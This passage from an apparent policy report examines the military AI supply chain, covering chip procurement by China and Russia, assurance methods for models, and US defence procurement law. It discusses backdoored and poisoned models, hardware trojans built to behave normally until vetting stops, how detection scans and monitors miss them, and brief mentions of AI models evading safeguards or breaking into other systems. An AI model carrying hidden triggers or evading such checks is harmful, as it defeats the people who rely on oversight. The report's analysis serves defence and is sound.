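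WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular accelerator. NVIDIA's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. Some buyers were operational units, including one that wanted servers for cracking passwords. Others asked for American chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which meets a rule about domestic equipment but doesn't reduce dependence on American chips.

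The title of WireScreen's report overstates its evidence. The Wire China points out in its account of the report that the records do not show whether the restricted chips reached the military. The records are good evidence of demand, but neither they nor McFaul and Bresnick's tenders can be used to measure how much the Chinese military uses such chips. A purchase in October 2026 is better documented. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s for its management school from a Chinese supplier despite being on an American blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

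The Chinese military also asks for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. Having designed the chips gives the United States little control over those models, because a finished model doesn't need the chips it was trained on.

Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and Chinese firms seeking military work have largely turned to Huawei's processors. That protects against an American backdoor, but it also makes more of the military depend on one company's designs. An American intelligence service that found a flaw in Huawei's AI chips could use it against many systems at once.

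### Russia's two suppliers

Russia depends more heavily on foreign parts. By August 2026, Ukraine had listed 5,816 of them from 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes a jet-powered Geran-4 drone that Ukraine shot down in August. Of its 98 identified foreign parts, 76 were American and 10 Chinese. Some parts in the Geran-4 and the newer Geran-5 dated from late 2025 or early 2026, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

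The Chinese parts offer a much better opportunity for sabotage than the American ones, although by this count the United States looks like the supplier Russia should fear. Texas Instruments and NVIDIA sell the same parts to customers everywhere, while a Chinese manufacturer builds the Geran-4's flight computer specifically for the Russian factory. Anyone who wanted to alter only Russian drones would start with that manufacturer. Nobody has reported such tampering. China has little reason to sabotage a partner, but Russia's safety depends on that remaining true.

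### Whether mutual exposure deters

If each side might be able to sabotage the other, both may hesitate to start a war, because neither can be sure its own drones will work on the first day. Using the same products gives them some further reason for restraint, since exploiting a flaw in a shared accelerator can reveal it to the enemy, who can then use it against the attacker's own machines.

But this is a weak form of deterrence. A threat has to be known to deter anyone, and a government that reveals a hidden fault gives the enemy a chance to remove it. Hacking also doesn't seem to frighten people much. In wargames and experiments discussed in War on the Rocks, players, including national security experts, were unlikely to escalate in response to cyber operations alone. The article questions whether such operations demand enough of the attacker to work as a signal.

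Hidden faults could make a crisis worse. If each update has a 20% chance of removing a backdoor, its owner may be tempted to strike before the next one. The owner may also start a war in the mistaken belief that the backdoor still works. If the other side's reconnaissance models fail during a standoff, its officers may be unable to tell sabotage from a natural trojan or a bad update, and could mistake an accident for the start of an attack. The Atlantic Council study found that military AI can worsen existing risks of accidents but does not produce "shock and awe" by itself.

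Open dependence on another country's supplies works better as a threat. China can threaten to stop selling magnets or batteries, and the United States can do the same with chips. Stating the threat doesn't weaken it. But using this leverage encourages the other side to find new suppliers. China's restrictions pushed Ukraine to make more of its own drone parts, and American export controls have helped Huawei win customers in China.

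## How assurance can show that a system is sound

A defence ministry can collect enough evidence to decide what an AI system may safely do, but it can't prove that the system is sound, just as NVIDIA couldn't prove that its H20 chip had no backdoor.

### Assurance, compliance, accreditation and testing

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is fit and safe for a stated use. People often confuse it with other things:

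- Compliance means following a rule, but the rule itself may be flawed, as the Dual_EC_DRBG standard was.
- Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risk, and the official may have incomplete information, as in the case of Microsoft's digital escorts.
- Testing means running the system and recording what it does. It provides evidence for assurance, but only about the conditions that the testers tried.

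Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the hardware and software that host a model need an authorization to operate. The model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment, whose results go into the host system's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, though staff must check that the model brings no unacceptable risk.

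The official who signs the authorization isn't responsible for how well the model performs, but should consider performance figures when deciding whether to sign. The Department of Defense accepts that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough.

### An assurance case for an image classifier

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim and the gaps that remain. Suppose an intelligence unit runs an image classifier on a secret-level server. The classifier picks out satellite image tiles that seem to contain a missile launcher, and analysts look at those tiles first. The unit claims that version 4 of the classifier finds at least 90% of launchers in clear daytime images from two named satellites, and that nobody has sabotaged it.

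Ordinary testing can support the first half of the claim. If the classifier finds 940 of 1,000 launchers in a random test set, the unit can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 92%. This estimate applies only to images like those in the test set, so a test without snow scenes does not show how well the classifier finds launchers under snow.

The second half is harder to support, because the unit needs evidence about every component.

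| Component | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Records of who supplied and labelled each image, and a sample that the unit's own staff label again | Poisoned images with correct labels |
| Pretrained model | The supplier's documents and a backdoor scan | A dishonest supplier, or a backdoor that the scan misses |
| Software | A list of packages and a scan for known flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |
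| Weights file | A signature that the server checks at every start | Sabotage before the signing |
| Accelerator | Purchase records, attestation, and comparison with another make of chip | A trojan that nobody has armed yet |
| Server and staff | Accreditation, clearances and access logs | A careless or disloyal insider |

The training images show how much work one row can involve. Suppose a dishonest labeller has marked 300 launchers as empty ground in a set of 100,000 images. If the unit's staff relabel 1,000 images at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300. But they will usually find only about three, which they could easily mistake for carelessness. The sample is much more useful if the unit looks up who made each error and checks that person's other work.

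The unit then has to decide whether the gaps are tolerable for the stated use. They probably are if the classifier only decides which images analysts see first, and a radar satellite searches the same area independently. The same evidence would not justify ignoring every tile the classifier rejects, or letting the classifier choose targets. The unit also has to revise the case for version 5. Someone outside the unit should try to refute the case, because people who want to use a system tend to look for evidence in its favour.

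### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) recommends ways to collect much of this evidence. The Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published it on 16 October 2025 for organisations in general, not specifically for armed forces. Seven foreign agencies joined as "co-sealing" partners for the March 2026 revision, according to the change list in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). They are the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, South Korea's National Intelligence Service, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the NSA.

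The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. In the current edition, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to:

- keep outside data on isolated machines until it has passed tests for malicious content and poisoning
- store models in file formats that can't carry executable code, which rarely has significant drawbacks
- keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved
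- train several models on different data and investigate when their answers diverge
- test models repeatedly in service, and protect the reference data from tampering too

Its advice on hardware is less thorough. It recommends treating AI hardware like any other technology, with signed firmware and a verified start-up. These checks are reasonable protection against altered firmware, but a trojan in the chip's circuitry would pass both.

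The Directorate suggests compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which it says can disrupt hidden malware but often reduces performance somewhat. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning, however, and compression can activate others, so an organisation that follows this advice should repeat its tests afterwards.

The Directorate doesn't say how often its measures succeed, and it warns that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". The October edition cited research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March edition changed this to "several organisations", which is wiser because a victim of successful poisoning may never discover it.

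### Which practices have measured evidence

Researchers have measured parts of most of these practices, but seldom how often a practice catches real sabotage.

| Practice | Measured | Left to expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills of materials | How complete the lists are | Whether they help buyers catch sabotage |
| Signatures | How well the mathematics resists published attacks | Whether the signer is honest and guards the key |
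| Reproducible training | Whether two training runs give the same file | Whether the data was clean |
| Red-teaming | How well software finds planted backdoors | How well people find unknown flaws |
| Runtime monitoring | Detection in a few laboratory experiments | How much it would catch in service |
| Fallback | Whatever a unit records in its own drills | Whether staff would switch in time |

### AI bills of materials

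An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software. It is most useful after someone finds a fault elsewhere. When the fake torchtriton package was discovered in 2022, an organisation with complete lists could have searched them for affected systems instead of inspecting every machine.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined how much information AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) contain. They started with 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used a free tool to generate an AIBOM for each model from the information its publisher had provided. Every AIBOM had the required fields, but fields on matters such as limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing. An AIBOM can therefore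 meet the format's requirements and still leave out much of what a buyer needs to know.

Erfan and colleagues measured whether fields were filled in, not whether the entries were true. Accuracy is a known problem with similar lists for ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) states that most studies of the tools that generate these lists report errors.

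A small trial had better results. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a checker that caught every structural or semantic error in 25 AIBOM files. The files were also good enough to rebuild the software in four isolated computing environments, which would be useful on a classified network. But 25 files are too few to establish that the checker is reliable. Even if all 25 had contained errors, a checker that misses one faulty file in 10 would have a 7% chance of catching them all (0.9²⁵).

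A dishonest supplier can leave the sabotage off the list. Some newer tools make this harder by recording the datasets and settings during training and then signing the record. Others rely on secure hardware for this record, so they have the same weaknesses as attestation.

### Signed files and reproducible training

To sign a model, its developer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the hash with a private key. If anyone alters a single weight, the hash no longer matches. The same method works for datasets. If a publisher recorded the hash of every image when the dataset was created, an attacker who later bought a lapsed web domain that had hosted some of the images could not replace them undetected.

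Strong evidence supports signatures, provided they don't use one of the older algorithms that the NSA wants replaced. But they can't detect any change made before publication, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

Reproducible training gives partial assurance about how a model was made. The developer hands over the data, code and settings, and someone else retrains the model and compares the hashes of the two sets of weights. A match is strong evidence that the model came from those inputs and that nobody edited the weights afterwards. If the buyer also supplies the random numbers used in training, retraining rules out the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in such numbers.

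Getting an exact match is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001. Accelerators do many additions at once, and the order can vary between runs. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they change the hash. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this slows the computation.

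Repeating the training also takes about as much computing as the original run. That is practical for the unit's classifier but unrealistic for a large commercial language model, and the model's vendor is unlikely to release the data anyway. If the data was poisoned, repeating the training exactly will reproduce the backdoor.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people attack a system on its owner's behalf. A team might search the classifier for triggers or try to get a poisoned file past the staff who import data. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is hard to interpret without knowing how good the team is.

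Suppose the unit thinks there is a 5% chance that its classifier has a backdoor. A clean report lowers that chance to about 1% if the team finds 80% of backdoors, but only to about 4% if it finds 20% of them.

The unit can measure how well its team finds backdoors by mixing models with deliberately planted backdoors into the set the team examines. The TrojAI program tested detection software this way. Its results are the best measurements available. They were good for image classifiers but poor for large language models in the last round. Even a team that does well on planted backdoors may do worse against a backdoor built by a foreign intelligence service.

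No set of guardrails can make a language model robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves this by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev's employer, NIST (2026), presents the proof as support for monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. This is sensible, because testing a fixed set of defences once can't establish that no prompt will get past them. But a successful prompt may exist and still be hard to find. The proof also concerns prompts, so it has little bearing on a classifier that receives only satellite images.

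### Runtime monitoring and fallback

Runtime monitoring means watching a system in service for unusual inputs, outputs or behaviour. Marcus Fowler of Darktrace Federal argues in AFCEA's *Securing the Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain May Require an Abundance of AI* that compromised hardware will behave normally until the buyer stops vetting it. Fowler's company sells monitoring software, but Warnecke and colleagues' trojan does work this way.

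The unit could monitor its accelerator by sending a random 1% of tiles to a second server with a different make of chip and comparing the answers. If a trojan makes the first server miss 20 launchers in a million tiles, the sample has about an 18% chance of including any of them. Comparing every tile would reveal all 20, and may be affordable for a small classifier. Neither comparison would detect a backdoor in the weights, because both servers would make the same mistake.

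Monitoring also depends on comparing the system's behaviour with a reliable record of normal behaviour. If the reference data was poisoned too, the comparison is worthless. An enemy can also attack the monitor, and the Department of Defense warns of hostile queries designed to make monitoring more expensive. The department requires monitoring, but officials may go without it if they document and justify their decision to accept the risk.

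Falling back to an earlier model or a simpler system limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem. The Department of Defense notes that staff can roll back a model packaged in a container, a self-contained bundle of software. Rolling back works well for a faulty update, but the previous version may have the same backdoor. The unit could instead switch to a simpler program, such as one that flags any large change between two images of the same place. That program would raise more false alarms, but it has no learned weights where an attacker could hide a trigger.

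If a unit can't use its classifier and falls back on analysts, the number of analysts limits how much it can screen. If the classifier screens a million tiles a day and the analysts can look at 10,000, they will cover 1%, so the unit has to choose the most important sites in advance. It can test this fallback by switching off the classifier for a day and counting what the analysts miss.

### How independent checks add up

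Suppose the unit uses three checks, each of which misses 30% of compromises. If the checks are independent, all three miss the same compromise only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if they all rely on the vendor's paperwork, one false document can defeat all three, and together they may miss up to 30% of compromises.

Most cases fall in between. The middle row of the table is for a case in which one compromise in 10 gets past every check, and the checks work independently on the rest. Each check still catches 70% of all compromises.

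| Relationship between the checks | Missed by three checks | Missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| One compromise in 10 fools them all | 11% | 10% |
| All rely on the same paperwork | 30% | 30% |

A fourth check adds almost nothing unless it can catch compromises that the first three miss. If those three rely on the same paperwork and together miss 30% of compromises, an independent check that catches only half of compromises would cut the misses to 15%. The unit would therefore gain more from running a mediocre test of its own than from sending the vendor another questionnaire.

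Checking a vendor's AIBOM, signature and test report means relying on the vendor. More independent checks include relabelling a sample of images, hiring an outside laboratory to scan for backdoors and comparing two makes of chip. Even these are not fully independent, because a skilled attacker will design the sabotage to pass every publicly known check.

The Pentagon encourages its organisations to reuse each other's assessments, a practice called reciprocity, which is part of the risk management approach it announced in September 2025. Reciprocity saves time and money, but a model that five commands accept because of one assessment has been checked only once. It has also become less certain that contractors will be audited by outsiders. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its contractor cybersecurity certification programme, which was due to begin in November, according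 to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

### The Pentagon's guide and the NSA's work

The second version of the Pentagon's AI security guide, dated 14 July 2025, is mostly advice. Military organisations can adapt it to their needs. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in use, but they should consult it when they upgrade a system or do its annual review. Its measures include a list of software components, integrity checks on models, and tests under realistic attack. If staff can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, an official can still approve the system by documenting the reasons and the remaining risk.

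Section 1512 of the annual defence law required the Pentagon to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect within 180 days of 18 December 2025, or by 16 June 2026 (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)). The policy has to cover model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report on how well current practices work was due on 31 August. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. Section 1533 also requires the Pentagon to assess all major AI systems under a standard framework.

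The NSA has mostly published advice jointly with other agencies. Its May 2025 guidance on AI data recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov. The NSA also co-published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, in December 2025 and on AI agents in April 2026. In October, NSA (2026) and its partners published 10 practices for handling incidents in which an agent under evaluation does something its user didn't intend, such as breaking into another system.

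The NSA centre responsible for this work is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The name reflects a change of vocabulary across the federal government, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The NSA is also reorganising into five "mission centers", one of them for AI. The agency's website lists the AI security centre under its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In September it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*).

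The NSA could also provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors' paperwork. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the government's new programme for testing AI models and wants access to all of them. But the programme is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

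By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon then had 378 reported uses of AI, a figure its officials gave to Congress's audit agency for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The military services and agencies are responsible for assessing each use, but three people can't look closely at much of their work.

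## Procurement rules and the cost of delay

An oversight office with three staff can't examine every supplier, so the Pentagon requires contractors to protect their own systems. It imposes this requirement mainly through their contracts.

### How a security requirement becomes binding

A law that orders stricter security does not usually bind a contractor by itself. The requirement typically goes through five stages:

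1. Congress tells the defense secretary to set a standard.
2. Pentagon staff write the standard or adopt an existing one.
3. The Pentagon adds a clause based on the standard to its purchasing rulebook, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS).
4. A contracting officer puts the clause into a contract, and a company signs it.
5. The company passes the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same information.

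Procurement rules can take a long time to develop. The Pentagon has been developing its cybersecurity certification for contractors for "the better part of a decade", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

One DFARS clause already requires contractors to protect controlled unclassified information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. For protection, it uses the standard NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements. Each company scores itself against them and posts the score in a Pentagon database. Every year, a senior official affirms that the company complies.

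Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that the False Claims Act covers officials who sign a false affirmation with reckless disregard for the truth, as well as those who lie. The government can recover three times its losses, and employees who report a false claim can receive a share of the money. One contractor paid $4.6 million to settle a case over inflated scores. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be honest, but a case can begin only after someone discovers that a score is wrong.

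### What Section 1513 covers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for AI and then amend DFARS, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft.

The law defines very broadly what contractors must protect. It lists source code, training data, model weights, details of the methods used to build a system, and the software used to judge whether the system is trustworthy. The surveillance drone's contractor would therefore have to protect the weights, the labelled footage, and the test software, from which an enemy could learn what the tests leave out. The list does not include chips, but it is not exhaustive.

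The law directly applies only to companies with a Pentagon agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI, which would include the drone's contractor and the cloud company that hosts its data. It does not directly cover the labelling firm that the contractor hires, the foundry that makes the accelerator, or the volunteers who maintain PyTorch. The Pentagon could make contractors pass the rules on to a labelling firm, but it could not bind the volunteers this way because they have not signed a contract.

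The strictest tier is for the most capable AI systems, the ones that skilled state hackers would most want to steal or sabotage. Contractors would have to protect them about as well as the government protects national security systems. That could mean very different levels of protection, because national security systems range from unclassified ones at Impact Level 5 to top secret networks. RAND's security levels don't appear in the law, and a contractor might satisfy this tier with security well below RAND's Level 5.

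The strictest tier is also awkward to apply to commercial models. If it covers only the Pentagon's copy, the vendor's other copies remain exposed. Extending it to every copy would mean the Pentagon was setting security rules for the vendor's whole business, and some vendors might prefer to lose the contract.

Congress required the rules to be "narrowly tailored" where practicable, so that a company that only stores a model doesn't have to follow rules meant for one that trains it. The secretary must also weigh how much the rules would reduce security risks against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. The law gives no formula for this, so the secretary could cite the requirement to justify light rules or strict ones.

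The law sets no date for finishing the framework or amending DFARS. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon sent one. Section 1513 gives an AI company no new obligations to the Pentagon until a contracting officer puts a clause based on it into a contract.

### The neighbouring sections

Section 1512, which requires the department-wide AI security policy, concerns the Pentagon's own conduct. The review due on 31 August had to cover unauthorised AI software as well as approved systems, including models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern", which the section does not list. Including unauthorised software was sensible because staff who find the official tools slow may turn to others that nobody has checked. It is still unclear whether the Pentagon met the section's deadlines, and such reports go to congressional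 committees and may never become public.

Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and its parent company High Flyer, and AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research or counterintelligence. The waivers are necessary because American analysts can't study the models that China's military uses without running them.

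A ban by country is harder to apply to open models than to products sold under their own names. A contractor could download DeepSeek's weights, train them further, rename the result and sell it as an American product, and the buyer would need reliable records of the model's origin to notice. The ban also doesn't cover American models that someone has sabotaged.

Section 1533 creates a team from across the Pentagon to write the common framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics. The team's progress is unclear. Until the framework is in use, each military organisation has to decide largely for itself what counts as an adequate assessment.

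Section 1521 of the same act, by contrast, sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud services, so they can't hold up an approval indefinitely. Section 1507 stops the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a specified certification. Congress evidently wants approvals to be both fast and thorough, which requires more staff or better tools.

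An older law, section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act, bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes processors and other chips to order, and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. As enacted, the ban starts on 23 December 2027, five years after the act became law, to give manufacturers time to change their designs. It should have little direct effect on the most powerful accelerators, which TSMC makes. It matters more for the cheap parts around them on a server or drone board, such as memory and power controllers. Suppliers can generally rely on certificates from their own suppliers without commissioning an outside audit, so a false certificate several companies down the chain could go unnoticed.

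### The suspension of outside audits

Congress wanted the Section 1513 framework to extend existing programmes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as one of them. CMMC was meant to check whether companies were meeting the security requirements they had already accepted, and it added no major new ones for most companies.

| Phase | Start | Main change |
|---|---|---|
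| I | 10 November 2025 | Companies assess themselves before they can win a contract |
| II | 10 November 2026, now suspended | Outside assessors check companies that handle controlled unclassified information |
| III | November 2027, now suspended | Level 3 reviews, the most demanding kind |
| IV | November 2028, now suspended | CMMC applies to all covered contracts |

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later phases. For now, it relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments. Companies must meet 15 requirements if they hold only basic contract information, and all 110 if they hold controlled unclassified information.

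The suspension did not immediately free every contractor. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements, but Fuentes and colleagues point out that a company whose existing contract includes them must keep meeting them until an officer changes the contract. Fuentes and colleagues also think programme managers can still demand an outside assessment in particular cases. The Department of War describes the paused programme as one that "may only require self-assessments".

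Officials gave the effect on small companies as the main reason for suspending CMMC. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that CMMC imposed "prohibitive compliance costs" and drove small businesses away, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. In the memorandum that ordered the suspension, she called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*).

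Certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to a Small Business Administration estimate cited by the law firm Troutman (2026). The Pentagon put the price of an outside assessment at about $105,000, less than a fifth of that. Most of the rest presumably goes to meeting the 110 requirements and documenting compliance, which contractors have to do with or without an auditor. Fuentes and colleagues put a small business's first-year cost of fixing its shortcomings at $148,200, and the suspension doesn't reduce it.

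The shortage of assessors was a better reason for delay. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Congress's audit agency, GAO, had warned that the Pentagon hadn't shown that assessors could meet demand. If 30,000 companies needed an assessment every three years, each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about two a week. Even a company with good security might then lose a contract because it could not get an appointment.

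### What the review found

The Pentagon set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days, by mid-September, and asked industry for comments. On 9 September officials were still working through "a flood of industry feedback" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The fullest account of the outcome is second-hand. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, summarises two October articles by Federal News Network based on internal Pentagon documents. The documents covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion about which information they had to protect. This undercuts the official explanation, since cancelling the audit solves none of the other problems.

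The task force listed possible changes. Assessors could get more consistent guidance, and officials could mark sensitive information more clearly. Over a longer period, the Pentagon could accept work done for other security standards or move to a newer edition of NIST's requirements. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. At the end of October, the Pentagon had not approved any of these options or set a new date.

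Clearer marking is probably the best of these ideas. A company that doesn't know which files are sensitive must either guess or protect everything, which is expensive. If the drone's contractor knew that only the footage from one region was sensitive, it could keep that footage on a small secure system and leave the rest of its network unchanged.

Companies that sell audits or compliance products have an interest in bringing the audits back. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party checks. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two industry surveys reached similar conclusions about contractors, but security vendors published both.

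Some evidence does not depend on such surveys. The $4.6 million settlement shows that a company's own score can be badly wrong. Fuentes and colleagues also cite industry reports that outside assessors had been finding breaches of export rules that the companies didn't know about and so couldn't have reported.

For AI, the loss is real but limited. A CMMC assessor checks such things as who can log in to a contractor's network and how the contractor responds to an intrusion. These checks make it harder for outsiders to steal weights or alter training data. The assessor does not examine the model, and a labelling firm can pass the assessment even if an employee marks trucks as empty ground.

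The suspension also unsettles the CMMC rules that Section 1513 builds on. The Pentagon can wait for a reformed CMMC and extend it to AI, or write separate AI rules now and risk having to rewrite them. Either way, vendors don't yet know what evidence they will have to produce or who will check it.

### Canada's version

Canada has chosen a similar system. In March 2025 its government announced the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification, which has three levels. Companies assess themselves at the first, an accredited outside body assesses them at the second, and the Department of National Defence does so at the third. The Canadian standard is based on the newer edition of NIST's requirements, while the American task force is still considering a move to that edition.

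Canada's plan resembles CMMC as it stood before the suspension, which could cause trouble for companies that sell to both Canada and the United States. If Canada requires outside assessments while the United States accepts self-assessment, Canada would have little reason to accept an American affirmation in place of a Canadian certificate, which would be stronger evidence. Like CMMC, the Canadian programme protects information on contractors' networks and is not designed to detect backdoors in models.

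### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11

While Congress was trying to require AI security through contract clauses, the president chose a voluntary approach for the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave the Pentagon 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of its information systems, and gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

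Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they break no rule if they decline. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

The classified test measures what a model can do to other systems. It is not designed to show whether anyone has sabotaged the model or could steal it. A model with a hidden trigger could receive a correct rating for its hacking ability and still carry the trigger after the review.

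The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might refuse to participate and that the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Gathering sensitive details about many models in government systems would also give spies a new target. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the work.

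The order set deadlines of 2 July and 1 August. The NSA's deputy director spoke publicly about a voluntary testing programme in August, so that part had probably begun. It is unclear whether the agencies completed the rest on time.

Three days after the order, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). It directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also directs the Pentagon, the NSA and others to work with companies on data centre security, for example through joint testing and technical help.

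These instructions are hard to satisfy together. No test can prove a model reliable, so an official who took "reliable" literally would approve very little, but one under pressure to make models broadly available will probably settle for less evidence. Neither the order nor the memorandum imposes a security requirement on contractors the way a DFARS clause does.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary programme may therefore suspect that refusing would bring penalties.

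### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would replace some of this goodwill with duties. Its title is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Within 180 days of its passage, the defense secretary would have to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Besides the 72-hour deadline for reporting stolen weights, Vincent describes two other timetables:

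- Companies would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material.
- At least once every 90 days, they would certify that the information they have given the Pentagon is still accurate and complete.

The information would include past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. Ordinary cyber incident reports might omit these cases, since a model can misbehave without an intruder. The bill's security guidance, by contrast, would be voluntary, so a company could truthfully report poor protection every 90 days without having to improve it.

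Banks argues that the Pentagon needs this visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand warns that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". One point in favor of their approach is that a vendor knows far more about its model than the Pentagon could learn by testing it. Complying with the bill would also be fairly cheap for large vendors, which presumably keep many of these records already.

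The 72 hours start only when the theft is discovered, which may be months later, if at all. The 90-day certificate is also a self-assessment. Without an auditor, the Pentagon would again depend on whistleblowers and the company's fear of lawsuits.

The $100 million threshold spares small companies, but it excludes many that matter to an attacker. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so those companies would probably meet the threshold, depending on whether regulators count the ceiling or the amount spent. A labelling firm with a $2 million subcontract would not, even if it handled all the drone's footage.

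### The fiscal 2027 act

Congress often attaches proposals like this to the defence act because it passes one every year. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027. The text drew on a bill the committee had approved in June and another the House had passed in July. It still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had released versions that still differed.

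The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would start a pilot programme on tools that automatically check the security of data used by AI systems (Section 234), order a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs (Section 243) and address the cyber hardening of weapons (Section 219). The pilot and the study are modest steps that would not directly oblige most AI vendors to do anything.

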